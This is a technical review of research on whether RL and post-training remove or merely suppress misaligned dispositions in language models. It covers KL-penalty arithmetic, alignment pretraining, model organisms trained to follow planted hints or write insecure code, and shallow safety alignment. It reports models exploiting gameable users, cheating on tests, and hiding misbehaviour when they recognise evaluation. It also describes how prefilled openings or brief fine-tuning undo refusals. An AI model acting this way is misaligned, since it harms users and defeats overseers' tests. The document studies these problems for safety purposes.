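Suppose developers add cupcakes in the last phase of RL, and the model takes them 20% of the time when that phase begins. The habit may date from pretraining, with no later stage having changed it. Or the rate may have been 1% until supervised fine-tuning, or an earlier phase of RL, raised it to 20%. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the log-odds rule gives these cupcake rates at the optimum:

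| Where the habit arose | Reference: base model | Reference: fine-tuned model | Reference: checkpoint from just before the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.37% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Earlier RL | 0.37% | 0.37% | 8.4% |

The model enters the last phase with the same habit in every row. The habit's rate at the start of that phase does not affect the optimum, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and $\beta$.

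If the habit is rarer in the reference model than in the current one, the penalty helps to remove it. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to the cupcake rate is the difference between the two models' log-odds, which is 3.2 when the current rate is 20% and the reference rate is 1%. The penalty therefore initially acts like an extra reward gap of $3.2\beta$ against the habit. At $\beta = 1$, removal begins about four times as fast as it would without a penalty, but at R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001 the effect is negligible.

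If the KL penalty uses the fine-tuned model as its reference, only a short training budget can preserve a proxy goal that the model first learned in RL. Ending the run early could leave much of a proxy goal in place, whether the model learned it in RL or earlier.

Using an older model as the reference can also undo earlier progress. Suppose fine-tuning had already cut a pretrained cupcake habit from 20% to 1%, and the developers then used the base model as the reference for RL. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum is still 8.4%, so RL would push the rate back up even though every cupcake lowers reward. In this example, RL raises the rate whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.31.

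Using a recent checkpoint as the reference avoids this problem, but the penalty then preserves whatever RL has just taught. R1-Zero regularly refreshed its reference model, so its penalty had this effect too, but only very weakly because $\beta$ was tiny. In recipes like that one, or with no penalty at all, the starting model probably matters more because it determines which outputs RL samples and supplies all the behaviour the reward never affects.

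### Pretraining on different portrayals of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built four models from scratch to measure what pretraining contributes. The models differed in how their training text portrayed AI, but each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first used unfiltered text, mostly from the web. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

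The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the current model's values and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503.

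All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 270,000 pairs of answers. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Its objective is derived from the KL-penalised objective, and the reference model is normally the fine-tuned model.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the rates on questions with matching documents when the prompt asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

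| Pretraining text | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | Above 9% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding aligned examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Most of the effect survived post-training, which narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned examples from 36 percentage points to 25.

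However, the model with extra misaligned examples started as the most misaligned of the four, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, with or without the helpful-honest-harmless prompt. If post-training had shifted its log-odds as much as the unfiltered model's, it would still have chosen the misaligned action about 40% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model. Assuming equal shifts in log-odds therefore gets even the order of these two models wrong.

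Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier work with toxic text. A model that has seen more bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. Corrections on a few examples would then transfer to many related behaviours. But when the researchers added misaligned examples only late in base training, misalignment increased and the increase lasted through post-training. They have no clear explanation for these dynamics.

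Aligned examples also worked when they came late. One version of the model received them only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that received the documents throughout.

These experiments are weak evidence about whether a limited RL run removes divergent dispositions, because they used no RL. The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the test questions covered deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. So premise 1 of the removal argument, that the divergence occurs on inputs in training, was largely false here. The 34% rate is better evidence about dispositions that post-training doesn't target than about ones it targets but fails to remove.

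The models were also too small for realistic tests in which they act on their own with tools, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds. The large effect of the aligned examples is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reversal between the unfiltered and misaligned models would be more convincing if a second set of runs reproduced it.

### The elasticity claim

If pretraining leaves such lasting tendencies, one reason may be that it uses vastly more data than later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, develop this idea under the name *elasticity*, which has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of behaviour. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it reverts when later fine-tuned in the opposite direction.

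One theoretical argument treats a language model as a text compressor, because a model that predicts text well can store it compactly by giving likely sequences short codes. Training on several datasets then resembles designing one code for all of them, and a code that minimises the total encoded length will favour the largest dataset.

Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences and assume that the probabilities in each tree follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences have much more probability than the rest. They then add a small third dataset, representing later fine-tuning. Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and $l$ the size of the new data divided by the size of the alignment data. If $\gamma$ measures how well the model compresses a dataset, they prove that

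$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\, \frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right)$$

when $k$ is large and $l$ is small. The symbol $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". With a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes on the order of a thousand times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring far more than the stiff one.

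This theorem is weaker support for the claim than it first appears. It describes a model that compresses all the data together, so the order of training doesn't matter, whereas real alignment training comes after pretraining. In the theorem, the fit to both older datasets also changes in the same direction, which would explain why a model loses its alignment training quickly, but not why it should return to its pretrained behaviour. In a version on the Peking University project page, the two fits move in opposite directions, but this version assumes that the new data resemble part of the pretraining data, so the return to pretrained behaviour comes partly from the choice of new data.

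To test resistance, the researchers saved a model at three points during supervised fine-tuning and had each version generate answers. They then compared training an earlier version on a later one's answers with the reverse. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss could also be lower only because the earlier version's answers were easier to predict, so this is fairly weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining.

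The rebound tests are more persuasive. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started out better but fell faster, and the decline then slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. It also appeared on film reviews when the negative examples came first.

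Rebound describes how later training changes a disposition, not how much of it remains when a run ends. The log-odds rule doesn't depend on how much data taught the model a habit. If two reference models take the cupcake equally often, a KL penalty protects the habit equally in both, even if one learned it from a trillion tokens and the other from a thousand examples. Elasticity could still make one of them harder to change with a given number of updates.

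### Later evidence for and against elasticity

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found partial support. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on different selections from the same harmless dataset. Examples with unusually large gradients left the models closer to their pretrained versions than examples with moderate gradients did. For one Qwen model, the KL divergence from the pretrained version was 0.14 after training on the large-gradient examples and 0.18 after training on the moderate-gradient ones. Attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 18.4% of the time after the large-gradient examples and 5.8% after the moderate-gradient ones.

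So how quickly harmless fine-tuning pulls a model back to pretraining depends heavily on the choice of examples. The high-gradient examples often had very short answers, which didn't match the models' longer style. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed from the aligned parameters towards the pretrained ones. They found only modest correlations, in the final layers, so the mismatch in format may explain part of the effect.

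*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It derives an equation for how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of aligned behaviour, and splits the change into two terms. The driving term depends on the new data, and the rebound term is defined by the model's current outputs, without reference to pretraining. In the simplest case, the rebound term pushes down whichever kind of behaviour is more common, and does so more strongly when that behaviour takes only a few forms.

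In their experiments, reversing the training quickly made safe models unsafe and misaligned models well behaved. More varied safety examples made the safe behaviour last longer. Huang and colleagues also found that models whose behaviour had returned to its original level still gave the text from their first round of fine-tuning a higher probability than the base model did. The difference was usually larger after a longer first round. A pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain these traces. Two models with the same cupcake rate can therefore respond differently to further training, which is also relevant to whether a habit can re-emerge after developers have deliberately removed it.

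Learning from documents, as in pretraining, doesn't guarantee that a disposition will last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model trained on about 3,000 synthetic documents to have compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, none of which penalised compassion. The documents came to about 5 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues added in their latest-stage version. That difference may explain why Tice and colleagues' effect lasted and this one didn't, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

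### What earlier safety training changes

Developers often run RL on models that have already had some safety training. This training can protect a model during RL even without a KL penalty, because if the model rarely produces harmful outputs, RL has few of them to reinforce.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this with 11 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters. A separate language model played the users and supplied the rewards. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rated answers by short-sighted preferences, such as wanting encouragement to start smoking. The models could also earn high reward from these users safely, for instance by improving their tone or asking questions.

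In a setting where the model acted as a therapist, larger chat models exploited gameable users less. Size alone does not explain this, because two base models of about 7 billion parameters, which lacked the chat models' safety training, became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. The chat versions of those two models showed little or no exploitation.

Each run used only 600 training prompts, with 5 answers to each, so gameable users received about 1,500 answers. A harmful strategy that occurred once in 5,000 answers would have had a 74% chance of never appearing among them. Here, sampling few answers preserves the good disposition, as it can also preserve a bad one.

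However, the protection was not reliable. Larger models exploited users *more* in two other settings, general advice and political questions. Early behaviour also did not predict which models would resist. Three Qwen models began the therapist runs with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user, yet the smallest later became more exploitative than models that had started worse. Eshuijs and colleagues checked 100 answers from each model before training. A sample of that size would usually miss a strategy that occurs once in 1,000 answers, but RL could still find and amplify it.

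A longer run that rewards the bad behaviour more consistently can overcome this protection. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules through synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and RL. They then ran RL that rewarded harmful answers to requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps, gpt-oss-20b without the rule training gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the models with the rule training did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were nearly the same.

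The earlier training thus slowed the change but did not stop it. Rewarding the model for following its rules on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the harmful rate still reached 65%. A model whose rules did not mention harm changed about as slowly, so the delay did not come from the rule that RL was training the model to break.

Some traits survived on inputs that the opposing reward didn't cover. After RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating, the models with the extra training still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on text tasks unlike those environments. After the maths-problem training, they also lied only slightly more than before. The earlier rules also affected the models' reasoning. In 92% of the cases where they gave a harmful answer, the models first argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b.

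Other evidence is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later RL for capabilities. But they also cite a 2026 experiment by Korbak and others in which some effects of alignment documents disappeared during later post-training.

A starting disposition can change the outcome of RL in the opposite direction from the one developers intended. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny trained their model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find flaws. They hoped this would keep a model that learned to cheat from becoming more broadly misaligned. The model expressed this view consistently, even when challenged. But after RL it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.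 The views a model expresses about a behaviour before RL can therefore be a poor guide to how RL will affect the model.

### The same protection for honesty

Refusing a harmful request was the divergent disposition in the maths-problem experiment, because the reward favoured compliance. Honesty learned from human text can also diverge from what the reward favours if raters sometimes prefer a misleading answer.

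Suppose the reference model answers a type of question honestly 90% of the time, and a misleading answer gets 0.2 more reward. The optimal rate of honest answers is 88% at $\beta = 1$, 55% at $\beta = 0.1$, and practically zero at $\beta = 0.001$. The tiny penalties in recent training recipes therefore protect honesty no better than the cupcake habit, and honesty would survive such a run mainly because the run was short or misleading answers were rare among its samples.

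A developer might trust the reward for coins and cupcakes but not the raters' judgement of honesty. The developer can't account for this difference with a single value of $\beta$, because it applies to both dispositions. If the dispositions appear on different prompts, the developer could use a weak penalty on the cupcake prompts and a strong one on the honesty prompts. If both appear in the same answers, the developer needs a better reward for honesty or a reference model without the cupcake habit.

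## Experiments that train out a known misbehaviour

Most of the experiments so far follow a model as it learns something new. To see how much of a misbehaviour survives training, researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave in a known way, creating a *model organism*, and then try to train the misbehaviour out.

### Removal and suppression

Suppose post-training brings the coin model's cupcake rate from 20% down to 1%. Perhaps nothing of the habit is left beyond that 1%. Or perhaps the attraction to gold things is still there and the model has learned something on top that holds it back, so that a small disturbance could bring the cupcakes back. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* cites evidence for the second picture, in which fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities and does not remove them. (A capability is more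 than the removal argument needs to eliminate. A model could remain perfectly able to take cupcakes and never do it.)

The misbehaviour rate right after training doesn't show whether the training removed the habit or only suppressed it, so experimenters need two more measurements. The first is the rate after further training on something unrelated. If the habit returns although nobody rewarded it, the earlier training had only suppressed it. The second is the rate after retraining on the data that taught the habit. Any model can learn a bad habit from bad data, so experimenters should compare the treated model with one that never had the habit. If the treated model picks it up faster, some trace of it had survived.

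### A model that follows planted hints

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, took all three measurements on two model organisms. For one of them, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint could be a piece of grading code, a metadata field, a system note or a claim that an expert had given the answer. In the example answers, the reasoning starts normally, turns to the hint partway through, settles on following it and then continues as if working the problem out.

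Each model answered 200 new questions, both with and without a hint. The exploit rate is how often the hint makes a model switch to the planted option, counting only questions it gets right without the hint. The rate was 26.1% for the original gpt-oss-20b and 70.3% for the organism.

To train the habit out, He and colleagues used another 1,000 questions with hints and gave each method a similar number of prompts and updates. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes over example answers that ignore the hint and reason their way to the true option. GRPO ran for 60 steps with 16 questions per step and 4 outputs per question, or 3,840 outputs in all. Each output received a reward of 1 for choosing the true option or −1 for choosing the planted one.

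The paper's own method, PEARL, is GRPO with extra starting points. It takes answers in which the model organism cheats, cuts them off at a random place, has the organism continue from there, and rewards only the continuation. The organism therefore practises recovering after it has begun to cheat. PEARL uses up to three times as many outputs as GRPO.

The GRPO and PEARL runs had no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). A penalty would have pulled the policy back toward the listed reference model, which is the model at the start of the run: either the organism itself or the organism after a short supervised warm-up. By the log-odds rule, at $\beta = 1$ with the organism as reference, even a fully converged run would have left an exploit rate of about 24%.

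| Method | Right after training | After unrelated training | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

All three methods brought the exploit rate far below the organism's and well below the original model's. GRPO cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about 33 in a very short run of 60 steps with no KL penalty. With a reward gap of 2, a converged run with a fairly strong KL penalty ($\beta$ of about 0.57) would have cut the odds by the same factor.

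That comparison is rough because He and colleagues tested the models by having them pick the most likely token at every step. This method could also hide part of the habit, since a model with a 10% chance of cheating on every question would rarely cheat when tested this way.

The unrelated training consisted of 6,000 worked solutions to maths and coding problems. It roughly doubled the exploit rate for each method. In log-odds, it undid about a fifth of what supervised fine-tuning and GRPO had achieved, and about a sixth for PEARL. So some of the improvement was suppression, but most of it lasted, and all three models stayed well below the original 26.1%. (A rise back towards the original model is also what elasticity would predict.)

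Retraining on 500 of the organism's own examples changed little, while 2,000 brought back much of the misbehaviour. He and colleagues describe PEARL as the slowest to relapse, and its misbehaviour rate did rise by the fewest percentage points. In relative terms, however, the rate rose about elevenfold, compared with about sixfold for supervised fine-tuning, so PEARL's advantage on this organism seems to come mostly from starting at a lower rate.

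A model might also learn to give the right final answer while its reasoning still points to the planted answer. He and colleagues checked this on 30 questions with hints. In the organism, 33% of the correct answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted answer. After each training method they evaluated, the figure was 7% or less.

### When reinforcement learning alone fails

On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the organism's exploit rate was 71.9%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 3.9% and PEARL to 1.6%. GRPO alone left it at 74.8%, and the model's accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%.

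He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of contrast among the sampled outputs, the same problem that slows the removal of dominant behaviours in the earlier calculations. The organism got only 9.7% of the hinted questions right. If it samples correct answers about that often, at most a third of its groups of four contain one to reinforce. A single pass of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO fixed this, and the exploit rate fell to 1.3%. Accuracy without hints was then 40.8%, below the 47.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

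Lack of contrast probably isn't the whole explanation. GRPO worked on the gpt-oss-20b organism, even though its accuracy on hinted questions was not much better, at only 14%. Also, a model that receives no signal shouldn't change, but this one became much worse at questions it used to answer correctly. The scoring may be partly responsible. GRPO gave −0.2 to an answer that was neither true nor planted, so in a group without a correct answer, it reinforced these other wrong answers. PEARL discarded them to avoid this.

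After training on those 6,000 worked solutions, the failed GRPO model's exploit rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2% and its accuracy without hints recovered to 50.8%, even though none of this training targeted the hints. So the habit was not hard to remove, although RL had left it almost unchanged. RL had failed to find the alternative within its budget, and ordinary worked solutions seem to have supplied it.

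A low exploit rate can also be misleading. He et al. tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the organism's cheating answers less likely. On Qwen3-4B this gave the lowest exploit rate of all, 0.6%, but the model had stopped following hints because it could no longer answer questions that contained them, getting only 0.7% right.

### A model with no trigger to aim at

For the other organism, He and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which led to emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave answers to open-ended questions that a language model judge rated as misaligned 29.5% of the time. For instance, it suggested expired medications when told that a user was bored.

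No particular cue sets this behaviour off, so the researchers couldn't write examples aimed at it. They trained on 500 general safety prompts instead, using the judge's score as the reward for GRPO and PEARL. The GRPO runs produced 3,200 outputs. The table below gives the share of misaligned answers on eight questions not used in training, before and after retraining on insecure code.

| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
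|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO after a warm-up | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| GRPO without a warm-up | 0.25% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| PEARL after a warm-up | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| PEARL without a warm-up | 0.13% | 0% | 0.12% |

The supervised warm-up that rescued GRPO on Qwen3-4B made both RL methods slightly worse here. The organism's misaligned answers were common but not dominant, so GRPO already had plenty of both aligned and misaligned answers to compare.

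Small differences in this table deserve little weight. A rate of 0.25% is two answers out of 800, and elsewhere the paper reports rates of 0.75% and 0% for the two warm-up runs. When three other language models judged the answers, the rate after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 3.75% to 12%, but the order of the methods before retraining was the same under all three judges.

Unrelated reasoning training barely affected the RL models. The supervised model improved, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

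The retraining results are the best evidence here on whether a trace of the misalignment survived. If it had, the treated models should have become misaligned again faster than a model that had never been misaligned. Instead, all of them relapsed more slowly than the original model learned the behaviour. However, the safety training may itself protect against the effects of training on insecure code, and this could outweigh a surviving trace. Giving the original model the same safety training, then training it on the insecure code, could separate the two effects.

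PEARL's advantage is clearer on this organism. GRPO with as many outputs per prompt as PEARL still reached 1.5% after 18,000 examples, so the extra sampling explains only part of the difference.

### Realignment with few examples

In a similar experiment at OpenAI, realignment took far less data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, only one ambiguous answer, 0.1% of the total, still counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

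If a run this short is enough to remove this kind of misbehaviour, a limited training budget does little to preserve it. Wang and colleagues' study of the model's internal activity suggests why. They found a pattern, which they call a toxic persona, that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Many kinds of bad answer may therefore share one cause, which would make the effects of training more likely to transfer between similar situations.

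Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 updates, and the model realigned with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one realigned with secure code. The researchers suggest that training on the original kind of data may reverse more of the earlier fine-tuning, while other data mainly suppresses its spread to other behaviour. They warn that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

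He and colleagues got a weaker result from the same remedy. They fine-tuned their model organism on 6,000 secure-code examples that Wang and colleagues had released, and 4.6% of its answers were still misaligned. The two experiments used different models and judges, so it's hard to say why their results differed.

A model that almost never misbehaves on a standard test can also misbehave more often in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The model looked aligned on the usual questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times as many as without the request. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

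That remainder is small, and it shrank as the amount of chat data grew. Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger one when they mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training. When 20% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for a Python string. The chat examples corrected the model on ordinary questions, but little in the data corrected it on prompts that looked like code. Premise 1 of the removal argument failed for the inputs where the misbehaviour remained. The lowest rates that He and colleagues found for the insecure-code organism come from questions without such a cue, so their tests may have missed a similar remainder.

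### Blocking a persona during and after training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, intervened directly on the suspected shared cause. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same texts after each of two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity were mostly along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects and existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

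Blocking the persona directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to none, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But when Nadaf let the fine-tune finish and blocked the persona directions only while the model was answering, misalignment fell by only about 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the finished model's weights failed. After one of them, the artificial push along the persona directions needed to make the model misbehave was no larger than before.

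So a disposition can need a certain internal structure to form, then depend on it only partly. Alternatively, blocking during use may be a weaker intervention, a possibility Nadaf leaves open.

The prevention result needs a serious qualification because blocking the directions during training also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tune was meant to teach. The model may have become unable to learn to play a bad character at all. All the results come from one model, and the failed edits all targeted related directions in the weights.

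Nadaf's results are compatible with the quick realignment of GPT-4o. Blocking and editing require the researcher to specify where in the model the disposition is, while further training adjusts whatever parameters affect the score. A developer who finds a bad disposition late might therefore do better to train against it than to edit it out.

### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training is easy to undo because it mostly changes a model's first few output tokens. They took harmful requests with prewritten harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models' predictions at each token of the answer. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

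Starting a model's answer with the first words of a refusal is usually enough to make it refuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pretrained model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

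When safety-trained models were given the opening tokens of a harmful answer to continue, their harmful rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

This is what one would expect from RL with a KL penalty. The KL divergence of a whole output is a sum over its tokens,

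$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot|y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|y_{<t})\right) \right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The average runs over openings that the model in training produces itself, and so does the average reward. Once the model almost never begins a harmful answer, neither term gives any noticeable weight to how it would finish one. Suppose the coin model has learned to turn towards the coin at the door. If somebody then carries it over to the cupcake, it may well take it, because training stopped visiting that spot once the model stopped walking there.

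Qi and colleagues make the same point about RL in words. They add that supervised data has a similar gap, because people don't naturally write examples in which a model starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses.

Two later papers trace the effect to the size of the updates. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that is strong at early token positions but weakens at later ones, which leaves the change incomplete. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model continues it consistently, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient.

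These explanations predict different results from a longer run. If the signal at later positions is weak but present, more updates should deepen the change. If the model never produces the openings that would lead it to misbehave, more updates of the same kind won't help, and developers have to add those openings to training.

Newer training methods also show that alignment need not be shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety using rewards that a program can check. It finds a large KL divergence from the base model throughout answers to safety prompts, with little change on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the request before deciding what to do. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spreads over that assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits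 the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings, but does not establish that post-training affects only style.

He and colleagues designed PEARL with this hypothesis in mind, but their results support it only in part. They tested a supervised method that, like one proposed by Qi and colleagues, trains on recoveries from bad openings. On the hint-following organism it did no better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with an exploit rate of 8.4% right after training and 35.4% after 2,000 bad examples. On the insecure-code organism the rate rose from 1.6% to 12.5% after 18,000 examples. Showing a model how to recover was much less effective there than having it practise, as PEARL does. On Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary supervised fine-tuning resisted 2,000 bad examples better than PEARL.

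### From implanted behaviours to ordinary ones

Implanted behaviours are convenient to study because premises 1 and 2 of the removal argument hold by design. He and colleagues knew what the misbehaviour was, and in the hint experiment every training prompt exposed it and the reward penalised it by two points. The experiment is therefore a good but easy test of whether a short run can remove a misbehaviour completely. A developer facing an unknown disposition that appears on one prompt in a thousand would get far fewer corrections from the same run.

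Implanted habits also come from relatively brief training. The hint-following model organism learned its habit in about 190 updates to a small set of added parameters. A disposition that a model picked up from billions of words of pretraining text, or over thousands of RL steps, may be connected to much more of what the model does. That could make it harder to train out, though more connections also mean more places where training can correct it.

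The most useful number for ordinary dispositions may be a baseline reported by He and colleagues. The original gpt-oss-20b followed planted hints 26.1% of the time, before anyone had implanted the habit. If the training had merely undone the implant, the rate should have returned to about 26%. Instead it fell to between 2% and 7%, and it was still at or below 12.4% after the unrelated training. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning and PEARL also brought the rate well below the original model's 19.8%. So the training seems to have reduced a habit that arose in the ordinary way, and with a small budget. Training the original model directly, rather than a model organism, would give better evidence of this. Following a hint attributed to an expert is also a fairly innocent habit, so the result is weak evidence about goals such as gaining power.

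Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and others (2025), who studied misalignment that emerged in a production RL setting and found that it still appeared in certain contexts after RL from human feedback. This matches the conditional misalignment in deliberately corrupted models, which suggests that the artificial set-up isn't the only reason the misalignment depends on context.

The model organisms are least informative about rare dispositions. They start with misbehaviour rates of 30% to 70%, where RL usually gets plenty of contrast between good and bad samples, and the tests can't measure very low rates well. About 117 of the 200 questions counted towards PEARL's exploit rate on gpt-oss-20b, so a rate of 2% is two or three questions. Under plain policy gradient, removal would only start to slow at around that rate, and a test of this size would show almost none of the slow phase.

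## Telling incomplete training from other reasons misbehaviour survives

When nobody planted a model's misbehaviour, people outside the company that trained it usually see only how often it occurs, such as in 3% of test scenarios. That rate doesn't show that training stopped too early. The misbehaviour could have survived for at least four other reasons, and longer training would not address some of them and would make one worse.

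### Five explanations and their signs

Each explanation predicts a different response when developers change the training or the test.

| Why the misbehaviour survives | Sign |
|---|---|
| Too few updates | The rate falls with more of the same training |
| KL penalty | The rate has levelled off, and falls when developers lower $\beta$ |
| Missing situations | The rate is low on the kinds of input used in training, and falls elsewhere only when developers add new kinds |
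| Faulty reward | The rate rises with more training |
| Concealment | The rate falls only where the model thinks someone is observing it |

In practice the signs are harder to read, because how far the rate falls with more training depends heavily on the algorithm. Suppose RL has brought the coin model's cupcake rate from 20% to 1%. If the run was too short, doubling its length takes the rate to 0.5% under plain policy gradient and to 0.04% under multiplicative updates.

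If a KL penalty is holding the rate at 1% and the reward gap is 1, then $\beta$ is about 0.31, and halving it moves the optimum to 0.04%. But under plain policy gradient, the fall from 1% to 0.04% takes at least 2,300 units of time, compared with 102 for the fall from 20% to 1%. A developer who lowers $\beta$ without lengthening the run could wrongly conclude that the penalty made no difference.

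Misbehaviour that survives because training left out some situations can look like the result of too little training. Some of what a model learns in the situations it was trained on carries over to new ones, so more training lowers the rate of misbehaviour in both. A gap between the two rates is a more useful sign that situations were missing. A faulty reward can also look like incomplete training at first, because behaviour may improve before it gets worse, as with over-optimisation. Two checkpoints are therefore not enough to show the trend.

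Concealment is the most troublesome of the five reasons because it makes the other signs unreliable. If training has taught the model to recognise tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall with more training steps merely because the model is getting better at recognising tests.

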